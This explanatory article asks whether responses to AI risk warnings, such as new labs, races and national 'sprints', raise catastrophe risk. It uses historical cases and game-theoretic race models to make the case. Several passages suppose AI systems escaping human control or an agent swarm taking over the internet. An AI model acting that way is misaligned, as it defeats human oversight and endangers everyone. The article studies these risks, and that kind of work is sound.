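# Responses to AI risk warnings that increased risk instead of reducing it

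## What does it mean for a response to a warning to increase the risk?

A warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public or private statement that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe unless people act. A response is anything people do because of a warning, whether or not the person who gave the warning wanted it. For example, researchers have changed careers, governments have written rules, and investors have put money into new companies. People who give warnings mostly hope to make a catastrophe less likely, but some responses may have made one more likely. People who study AI risk disagree about which ones did and by how much.

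The catastrophe is usually that AI systems more capable than people escape human control, or that a hostile state or criminal group uses AI to do enormous harm, for instance by creating a disease that kills most of the world's population. An ABC News article, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), traces the worry back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Much of the worry is now about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2023 AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

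Warnings also come from inside the labs that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In the same week, two safety researchers, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, announced that they had resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of racing towards superintelligence (Choe, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*). The more than 100 experts who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) differ widely on how likely a loss of control is, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

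### The sleepwalk argument

People who forecast catastrophe are often criticized for ignoring how society will respond. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, the philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) argued that forecasters tend to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He called this "sleepwalk bias" because such forecasters picture a society that walks into disaster asleep. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing that would head off a bloody revolution, and others expected resources to run out or computers to fail en masse at the start of 2000. Schubert thought that in most of these cases a catastrophe could have happened, but determined and ingenious people prevented it.

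As an invented example, suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, and there is a 90% chance that people will act. The overall chance of disaster is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5%, or 9.5%. Anyone who takes the 50% as a forecast of what will happen overestimates the risk by a factor of about five.

Schubert saw two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse warnings with predictions. He uses "prediction" for what a person would bet on, all things considered, and "warning" for what the person thinks will happen unless somebody takes appropriate action. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, makes a similar distinction. Its glossary, *Annex I*, reserves "projection" for statements that depend on assumptions which may not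 come true. A conditional forecast is a numerical statement of this kind, giving the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that some stated event or policy happens.

Amodei's statement of September 2026 is clearly a warning. He said that without a slowdown, AI could within six to twelve months be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. He could believe that and still think such a takeover unlikely, if he expected the industry to slow down. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 AI safety paper with Amodei and others, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The quotation includes no such condition, so a reader would naturally take it as a prediction.

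There is a reason to blur the two on purpose. Everybody knows that people will do something about a looming disaster, Schubert observed, so a statement about what follows if nobody acts may not move anyone much. A flat prediction of disaster moves people more, and in moving them it may make itself false. (Forecasts that alter their own outcome are awkward to score, and the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts instead.)

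Schubert called the bias a pro tanto reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, to worry less about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. He allowed that people who study these risks might already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. One reader compared his view to a "law" by the cartoonist Scott Adams, which says that humanity always finds a way around a slow-moving disaster it can see. Schubert did not accept the comparison. He replied that stronger considerations might point the other way, and that people might be too optimistic on the whole.

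Schubert's evidence was a handful of remembered cases. A reader countered with the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis, where people had time to act but didn't. Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens, and was claiming only that people expect it more often than it occurs. That distinction is fair, but it also shows how hard his claim is to test. Another reader suggested checking how a representative sample of past predictions and warnings turned out, but conceded that this would be difficult. Nobody in the discussion had such a sample, so the size of the bias is unknown.

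Schubert later added some conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- People cannot easily tell whether it is coming.
- More immediate concerns crowd it out.
- Conflict, or the temptation to leave the cost to others, blocks cooperation.
- The problem is technically harder than it looked.

He tentatively named AGI as a danger that is hard to observe. By late 2026 at least two other conditions seemed to apply. Amodei's timetable left little time, and Benton wrote that safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race", since a company that stops only makes room for less conscientious people. Success with the computer problem of 2000, which had a known date and a known fix, is weak evidence about a danger that has neither.

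### When the response raises the risk

Schubert's conditions concern whether people notice a danger in time and manage to deal with it. They don't cover people who notice at once and act energetically but make matters worse. According to the sleepwalk argument, the risk is lower than forecasters think because people will respond, but this follows only if the responses lower the risk. So someone who fears AI can agree with Schubert that society will respond and still reject the conclusion. In the invented example, if the chance that people act stays at 90% but their action raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60%, the overall chance becomes 59%, and the forecaster who ignored responses was too optimistic.

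Schubert came close to this point himself. He wrote that optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating, and that it would be dangerous to let talk of sleepwalk bias weaken efforts against existential risk. In that case, reassurance increases the risk because people stop working on the problem. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) similarly criticized pessimism, calling the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. The reply to Schubert adds the possibility that people take a warning seriously and do a great deal in response, but their actions increase the risk.

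OpenAI is an obvious example, since its founders gave the dangers of AI as one reason for starting it. By April 2017, a commenter on a post titled "OpenAI makes humanity less safe" had linked to Schubert's essay. Warnings may also have contributed to a race, in which each side gives up some safety because it fears losing to a rival. And they may have encouraged a security framing, in which governments treat AI mainly as a matter of national survival or of advantage over a rival state.

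To test such charges one needs a definition. A response is maladaptive if it leaves the risk higher than it would have been otherwise:

P(catastrophe with the response) > P(catastrophe without the response)

The sign of a response is the sign of the difference between these two probabilities, negative if the response lowers the risk and positive if it raises it. This definition makes sense only if human choices can change the risk. Amodei believes they can, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejected the picture of AI as a throw of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

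The right-hand side of the inequality is difficult to estimate because nobody can observe the world it describes. Comparing the risk before and after a response doesn't solve this, because AI systems grow more capable in the meantime, and the risk may rise even if the response helped. Correlations also mislead. Towns with flood walls probably flood more often than towns without them, because the towns that build walls are on rivers. The comparison also has to cover the total risk from every kind of catastrophe, since a response could make it harder for terrorists to misuse AI but make a loss of control more likely.

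The word "maladaptive" comes from climate research, where adaptation means adjusting to a changing climate. The IPCC glossary defines maladaptation as actions that "may lead to increased risk of adverse climate-related outcomes", now or in the future, and says it is most often unintended. Friederike Otto, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, gave the example of a dam that protects a small urban area from flooding for a while but makes things worse along the rest of the river, in a wire story that The Jakarta Post ran as *Maladaptation* (2022). Sea walls may also push water onto neighbouring areas and give the people behind them a false sense of security, according to BloombergQuint's *Climate Responses That Backfire Are a Growing Problem, IPCC Says*. The IPCC's definition is wider than the inequality above because it includes less equitable outcomes and lower welfare, and requires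 only that an action could cause harm. The narrower test is more useful for AI warnings, where the dispute is over the probability of catastrophe.

Climate researchers used to assess risk from three parts: a hazard such as a heatwave, the exposure of people or property to it, and their vulnerability. In *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (2021), Simpson, Mach and colleagues proposed adding the response as a fourth. In one of their cases, warming reduces open-water catches in the Caribbean, so small-scale fishers turn to the shallows and to fast techniques that damage coral reefs. The reefs absorb most of the energy of incoming waves, so the damage leaves the same communities more exposed to hurricanes. An assessment that counted only the warming would miss this added risk, and one that assumed fishers would adapt successfully would wrongly treat their response as lowering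 the risk. The IPCC has taken up the general point. In *Point of Departure and Key Concepts* (2022), Ara Begum, Lempert and colleagues wrote that the total risk in a place may differ from the sum of the individual risks if assessors leave out interactions and the risks from responses themselves.

Simpson and colleagues noted that a decision-maker may knowingly accept a higher risk elsewhere to solve the problem he or she cares about most. A government that speeds up its AI programme because it fears a rival could be doing this.

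*'Maladaptation': how not to cope with climate change*, a version of the wire story that quoted Otto, cites a study of more than 300 adaptation initiatives, a third of which may have had unintended negative consequences. That figure should not be applied to AI. An initiative with some bad consequences may still do good overall, and Reckien and colleagues (2023) concluded that researchers do not yet understand well enough when adaptation reduces risk and when it increases it. Climate researchers can inspect walls, dams and fisheries, but nobody has watched an AI catastrophe happen or fail to happen because of a particular response, so for AI both sides of the inequality are estimates. As with climate adaptation, a calculation of AI risk should still include the effect of the response, which may raise or lower the risk.

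### Harmful effects, net harm and mistakes

Someone who blames warnings for the danger may be making any of three claims:

1. *The warning had a harmful effect.* At least one response to it was maladaptive.
2. *Its net effect was harmful.* Taking all the responses together, a catastrophe is more likely than in the counterfactual, the world in which nobody gave the warning.
3. *Giving it was a mistake.* Given what the person could have known at the time, some other choice, such as silence, different wording or a private conversation, had better prospects.

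A warning can have a harmful effect without raising the overall risk or being a mistake, but people often treat evidence of the first as proof of the other two. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% when a scientist publishes a warning. An investor reads it and founds a lab that takes less care than its rivals, which by itself would raise the chance to 11%. A government also reads it and makes labs submit to outside tests, and with both changes the chance is 8%. The warning had a harmful effect, since the world would be safer without the new lab, but overall it lowered the risk by two percentage points. If the scientist had good reason to expect roughly this result and had no better option, publishing was not a mistake.

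Small changes to the story would make the verdicts differ in other ways. If the scientist knew that a private briefing would have persuaded the government without reaching the investor, publishing was a mistake even though it helped. If the government had promised the tests and then unexpectedly lost an election, publishing would have done net harm, but the scientist might still have chosen well.

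Showing that a warning had a harmful effect takes less evidence than showing that it did net harm. For a harmful effect, a researcher can trace one chain from the warning to a dangerous project and argue that the project would not have happened anyway. A founder may say in an interview which book or conversation persuaded him. Showing net harm requires accounting for everything the warning led to, including the careless projects that people dropped because of it, which leave few records. The documented history of AI warnings therefore probably makes them look worse than they were.

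## Have warnings about other dangers made them worse?

Some warnings about other dangers probably made those dangers worse. The best-known examples concern the atomic bomb, ballistic missiles and biological weapons. Flood protection has backfired in a similar way. It is often easier to show that a response did harm than to show that the warning caused it.

### The Einstein–Szilard letter

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he and another physicist, Leo Szilard, had written. They told Roosevelt that uranium might soon become an important source of energy, that it might also make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany seemed to be interested.

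Szilard had first tried secrecy. After thinking of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he asked the British authorities to keep his patent on it secret. When physicists announced the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, he asked his colleagues not to publish about chain reactions. Scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France published anyway, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explained in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014).

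Roosevelt responded within days of hearing about Einstein's letter in October 1939. He set up a committee to study uranium because he did not want Hitler to be the only one with atomic bombs, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says there is "no doubt" that the letter was vital to the American bomb programme.

Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, though he calls this speculative. He points out that the committee set up after the letter mostly produced reports, and that by 1941 it had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. The push to build one came from Britain, where a similar committee had decided that a bomb would be much easier to make than the Americans thought. A British emissary persuaded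 Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime research, and Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The Army took over in 1942, and the work became the Manhattan Project.

His argument makes the letter less important, but not the fear that prompted it. Serious British work on the bomb began after two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, warned in 1940 that Germany might be developing one. Perhaps Szilard's warning wasn't needed because other people were giving the same one, in which case the warnings could have had a large effect together even if no single one made much difference.

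Germany's leaders decided against a large atomic bomb programme in 1942, partly because it would have taken three or four years and the arms factories needed the materials and workers. By November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had established that Germany had no bomb and would not get one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Manhattan Project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, asked to leave when he learned that the Germans had given up, and an intelligence officer insisted that he tell nobody why. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that many of the other scientists said they stayed to see whether the bomb would work. Others said they expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or that they worried about their careers.

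Szilard stayed too, but he tried to restrain what he had helped start. In March 1945 he wrote a long memorandum arguing for international control of atomic weapons, according to the Department of Energy. Einstein wrote him another introduction to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died before it led to anything. A meeting with James Byrnes, the next secretary of state, went badly. In July, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. He and 69 co-signers warned that if rival powers held such weapons without control, cities everywhere would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". After the war he published an open letter, *To Stalin*, on how to end the deadlock between the United States and the Soviet Union, but none of these efforts prevented the arms race.

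In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) argues that the nuclear weapons programme made a catastrophe more likely. He thinks scientists' advocacy may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, since a peacetime government would have struggled to justify spending 0.4% of national income on them in a single year. The Soviet Union then caught up in four years with the help of spies. Belfield suggests that international control might have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

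A later bomb could also have been worse, because two hostile powers might have acquired it at about the same time, before anyone had seen what it did to a city. Szilard, who petitioned against using the bomb in July 1945, had made part of this argument himself eighteen months earlier. In January 1944 he urged Bush to speed up the work because he thought the public would not understand the bomb, or make the sacrifices that peace required, unless it was used in the war.

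According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said that he would not have lifted a finger had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. But nobody knew that in 1939, and Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew. So even if the letter did net harm, writing it may not have been a mistake. The decision to continue at the end of 1944 is harder to defend on the same grounds, since by then the Allies knew there was no German bomb to deter.

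### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. In November the Gaither Report, written by a government panel, warned President Eisenhower that the United States was falling behind. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. That would have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground and prevent the United States from retaliating.

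The missile gap did not exist. A US *National Intelligence Estimate* from September 1961, later published by the State Department, concluded that the Soviet Union had only a few ICBM sites in operation or under construction. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, remembered the figure as four Soviet missiles, compared with about forty American ones.

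The warnings depended more on assumptions than on observation. In an earlier *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts admitted that they had too little direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was building missiles, and that they had partly relied on general ideas about Soviet strategy and manufacturing. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. But British analysts came closer with much the same raw intelligence, and the US Army and Navy expected only a few missiles. Ellsberg told The Real News that Eisenhower did not believe in the gap either, but Ellsberg's colleagues regarded the president as a doddering old man who spent his time playing golf.

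Belfield estimates that the alarm led the United States to build its ICBM force about five years sooner than it otherwise would have. The alarm did not start the programme, because the United States attempted its first ICBM launch in June 1957, two months before the Soviet test. It may have added to the programme's speed and scale, but the Air Force had its own reasons to want missiles. According to the military history writer Gresham, the Air Force pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the country eventually built.

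Like the Manhattan Project, the build-up continued after officials learned the truth. This suggests that such programmes are hard to stop once many people's careers and budgets depend on them. But it also weakens the case against the warning. If the United States kept building missiles after learning there was no gap, it might have built a similar force even if nobody had claimed there was one.

Some responses to the nuclear danger in those years were helpful. Belfield notes that the founding works on arms control appeared in 1960 and 1961, and that people from the seminar behind them later contributed to the two powers' first nuclear arms agreement, in 1972.

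### The al-Qaeda memo

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter in Kabul, bought two computers stolen from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one of them, according to ArtsJournal (2004). The files included an April 1999 memo from Zawahiri to al-Qaeda's military chief about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that despite the extreme danger of these weapons, his group "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". This happened, he said, because the enemy kept worrying aloud about how easy the weapons were to make.

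In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. It exists when merely drawing attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data increases risk, even if the idea or data is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must work out which of countless options are worth pursuing, and experts shorten that search when they discuss what frightens them most. The hazard is greatest when the experts are right, because an attacker can use an accurate list of a country's worst weaknesses to choose targets.

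The memo is unusually direct evidence, because in it the person who responded to the warnings privately named them as the cause. But he may have been exaggerating to make a point to his colleague, and al-Qaeda had other reasons to be interested in such weapons. Harmouch (2026) traces its work on them to a longstanding ambition, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. A Japanese cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway had also been reported worldwide. The warnings may have steered an existing ambition towards particular weapons, but they probably did not create it.

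The programme achieved little, and al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack. The warnings may still have raised the risk, since a group that tries to make such weapons is more dangerous than one that has not thought of it.

Keeping quiet can also be dangerous. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He also thought it possible that studying existential risks does more harm than good, though he expressed the hope, without presenting it as a finding, that the opposite is true ("one likes to believe").

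### The levee effect

In the 1940s the geographer Gilbert White argued that people were largely responsible for their own flood losses, because they chose to build on flood plains. Researchers now call one way this happens the "levee effect". A levee, or flood bank, keeps out ordinary floods, so people come to think of the land behind it as safe and build there. When a larger flood comes over the top, it destroys much more than it would have without the levee.

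Suppose a flood destroys all 1,000 houses on a flood plain once every 10 years on average, for an expected loss of 100 houses a year. A levee then cuts the frequency to once every 100 years, and the expected loss falls to 10. If the added safety attracts builders until there are 20,000 houses, the expected loss rises to 200 a year, twice the original figure. If there are only 5,000 houses, the expected loss is 50 a year, so the levee has still helped on average, but the worst flood now destroys five times as many houses. People who care mainly about the largest disasters could reasonably object to the levee even though it lowers average losses.

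Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, used this reasoning to explain the destruction of New Orleans in 2005. He described a "safe development paradox", in which the federal government substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses by trying to make hazardous areas safer. This mechanism does not require a rival or an enemy. It is unclear how much of the building would have happened anyway, since people had lived beside the river in New Orleans for three centuries. According to Burby, local governments can reduce the losses by planning for the hazard, but they often pay too little attention to it.

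### How far the cases apply to AI

Belfield wrote about the bomb and the missile gap because he feared that the same thing would happen with AGI. He worried that well-meaning people would come to believe that a dangerous rival, most likely China, might build AGI first, and would then campaign for an American "sprint". A sprint funded at 0.4% of national income, the Manhattan Project's peak share, would have cost about $84 billion a year when he wrote. Some Americans have since called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

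Einstein and Szilard, however, feared a weapon that its owner would control, so having one too offered some protection. Many people who warn about AI think nobody will be able to control it, and if they are right, building it first offers no protection. Anyone who believes the whole warning has less reason to race than Roosevelt had. The danger comes from people who believe only half of it. A politician who accepts that AI will be enormously powerful, but not that it may escape control, has a strong reason to hurry.

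Warnings may also have done less to speed up AI than they did to speed up the atomic bomb, because companies can sell AI and would have wanted to build it even if nobody had called it dangerous. Nobody could sell an atomic bomb in 1939, so the work depended on persuading a government to pay for it.

An attention hazard is largest when few people have noticed the idea. A general statement that AI is powerful would have drawn more new attention to AI in 2010 than in 2026, when almost everybody has heard it. A warning that describes one way of misusing AI could still help somebody choose that way. The levee effect could apply if safeguards that prevent small accidents make people confident enough to hand over more important decisions to AI systems.

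People remember and retell these cases because something went wrong, so the cases don't show how often warnings backfire. A search for failures could turn up the same few stories whether backfiring was rare or common. A reader of Belfield's essay complained that he had built it around two cases that supported his view and mentioned contrary ones only in passing. In one contrary case, American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949. Belfield agreed that he could not show a general pattern and said he had wanted to tell a cautionary tale.

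A search for warnings that worked would turn up different cases. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The year-2000 computer repairs probably count as a success too, though people still disagree about how much of that work was necessary. The ozone warning also had a harmful effect, because some of the gases that replaced chlorofluorocarbons warm the climate, but hardly anyone would conclude that Molina and Rowland should have kept quiet.

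## How can a warning make competitors take less care?

A warning can make competitors take less care by bringing more of them into a race or by making them more afraid of losing it. It can also make them more careful if it convinces them that an accident would ruin the winner along with everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI, which makes it possible to compare these effects.

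### A race between two teams

Each team in the model has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff depends on what happens:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
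- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe
- 0 if the winner, whoever it is, causes a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader takes care s, the follower can overtake it by taking slightly less care than s − D. The follower's payoff is then almost s − D, since that is roughly its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. So the follower accepts defeat only if

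(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

The leader takes a level of care equal to D/e. If it took more, it would lose the race, and taking less would make a disaster more likely without improving its chance of winning. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can take full care.

For example, suppose D is 0.2 and e is 0.5. If the leader tries to take care of 0.6, the follower can win with care of just under 0.4. Winning is then worth about 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the follower cuts its precautions. The leader then has to cut its own to get back in front, and this continues until the leader's care is down to 0.4. At that point the follower gets 0.2 whether it wins or lets the leader win, so it stops cutting, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If e rises to 1, the leader's care falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, even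 though the technology is no more dangerous and neither team's capability has changed.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. With µ = 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1), because n random points divide a line into n + 1 pieces of equal average length. If e is also 1, the leader's care equals the gap, so the expected chance of disaster is n/(n + 1), or 67% for two teams, 75% for three and 83% for five. The risk rises because each added team makes it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader.

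These percentages are not estimates of the risk from AI, because nobody knows how to measure a real lab's capability or care on this scale. The model is more useful for working out which changes raise or lower the risk.

### What a warning changes

The model contains no warnings, but a warning could change the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e). Someone who reads that AI will transform the world may decide to start a lab, which raises n. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge, which lowers it. Founders who start a lab because they distrust the existing ones presumably care who wins, so they might cut precautions to overtake a rival. A new lab that didn't care who won would add little danger, because it would never cut precautions for that reason.

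The effect on enmity is more complicated because e combines several judgements. Let W, L and X be the values that a team puts on winning safely, on a rival winning safely and on a disaster. Rescaling them so that winning is worth 1 and disaster 0, as the model requires, gives

e = (W − L)/(W − X)

The table applies this to two states with invented values. The leader is ahead by 0.2 throughout, and both states believe the warning.

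| What the warning convinces both states of | W | L | X | e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 | 60% |
| The winner will gain far more than they thought | 30 | 0 | −10 | 0.75 | 73% |
| The rival would use AI to dominate them | 10 | −10 | −10 | 1 | 80% |
| A disaster would be far worse for them than they thought | 10 | 0 | −30 | 0.25 | 20% |
| The rival and a disaster are both worse than they thought | 10 | −10 | −30 | 0.5 | 60% |

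A typical warning about AI contains several of these messages. The part about AI's power raises e and the part about losing control lowers it, so whether the warning raises or lowers e overall depends on which part people believe. Officials who treat AI mainly as a contest with a hostile state are likely to remember the part about power.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached similar conclusions with a more general version of the model. They found that states take less care when enmity between them is greater, either because they are old rivals or because the technology would give its owner a large advantage. They also found that a race usually becomes safer, and never more dangerous, as the average harm a disaster would do to the competitors rises.

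The effect of a warning also depends on who believes it. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but the limit of D/e comes from the follower's temptation to overtake. If the two teams' enmities differ, the follower's sets the limit. A warning that frightens only the leader therefore changes nothing in this version of the race, because the leader still loses if it takes more care than that limit allows.

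Writers on AI disagree about how high e is for real governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view, common among people who favour racing, that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. One of its reasons is that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states, with the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence as one variable, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. If that is right, governments could slow down without trusting or liking each other, but only if they believed that losing control would be very bad for them.

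### Knowing about rivals and knowing about the danger

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, skill counts for more than in the earlier examples. The paper's formulas then give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

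A team that knows nothing about its position has little reason to cut corners, because doing so may be unnecessary or useless. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When all teams' capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts corners if it sees a rival close behind. But making capabilities public can also lower the risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public.

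In this model, the team with the better score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, with a number called decisiveness that sets how reliably a small lead brings victory. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In one simulation, public information became the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of 6, where a team whose score is ahead by 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. In less decisive races, public information is safer because teams that are far apart learn that they have little to gain from cutting corners.

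Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile gap as one example. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by credibly showing how few missiles it had. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk, since people who expect a small lead to decide the race will give up more safety to get one. Even a true warning that AGI is very near could have the same effect.

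All of this concerns information about capabilities, such as learning that a rival is six months behind, rather than information about hazards, such as learning that AI systems of a certain kind tend to escape control. Every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model already knows exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of care, so their result does not show that telling people about the hazard is dangerous.

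Knowledge of the hazard matters more in a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can race at full speed, or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. The outcome depends on how large the hazard is:

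- *Low hazard:* only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its strategy alone.
- *Medium hazard:* both racing and pacing are stable.
- *High hazard:* pacing is stable and racing is not.

The lower boundary is the extra profit growth firms get when both race instead of pacing. The upper boundary is the growth one firm gives up if it paces while its rival keeps racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but a leader who slows down for a while against a determined racer gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. So if firms had believed the hazard was 0.4, a convincing warning that it was 0.9 would make restraint possible but not guarantee it.

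Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy about capabilities makes restraint harder, because a firm whose progress stays hidden can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues' earlier result differs because the teams in their model choose how much care to take only once, so they can't use what they learn about each other to keep a bargain.

Real people may respond to the hazard less than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player who chose "Safe" moved one step. A player who chose "Unsafe" moved one and a half steps and earned more right away, but became more likely to suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

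Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also tended to make them less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test these last two patterns, so the evidence for them is weaker. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a bigger number in a warning will change behaviour. But the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test whether competitors become more careful when a disaster would hit them all.

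### Safety improvements that encourage deployment

A warning may lead people to work on making AI safer, and in some conditions this too can raise the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but also a higher chance of causing a disaster that harms both states.

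In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. What the states do depends on how risky the most powerful version is:

- *Above about 20%:* neither state uses the technology while one is behind. If they draw level, they use only the weaker version.
- *Between about 17% and 20%:* the state that is behind waits, and the leader uses the weaker version. If they draw level, both use the most powerful one.
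- *Below about 17%:* both states always use the most powerful version they can.

Suppose researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%. States that would have waited, or accepted a 5% risk, now accept a 16% risk. A disaster becomes more likely even though the technology is safer. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. If researchers then reduce the risk from 16% to 6%, the chance of disaster falls, because the states were going to use the technology anyway.

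The researchers chose the numbers that determine the exact thresholds. Their result does not mean that safety research usually backfires. They found that a large enough improvement always helps, and that improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, since hostile states may already be using the riskiest version. They suggest that safety researchers should sometimes wait to share a modest improvement until they have made a larger one. That advice applies only if fear of an accident is making states hold back, because otherwise waiting just prolongs the danger.

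### What happens when the assumptions change

Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of teams in advance, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues, so their models show the effect of an extra competitor but not whether a warning would attract one. More teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 2% risk for two teams and 0.5% for five.

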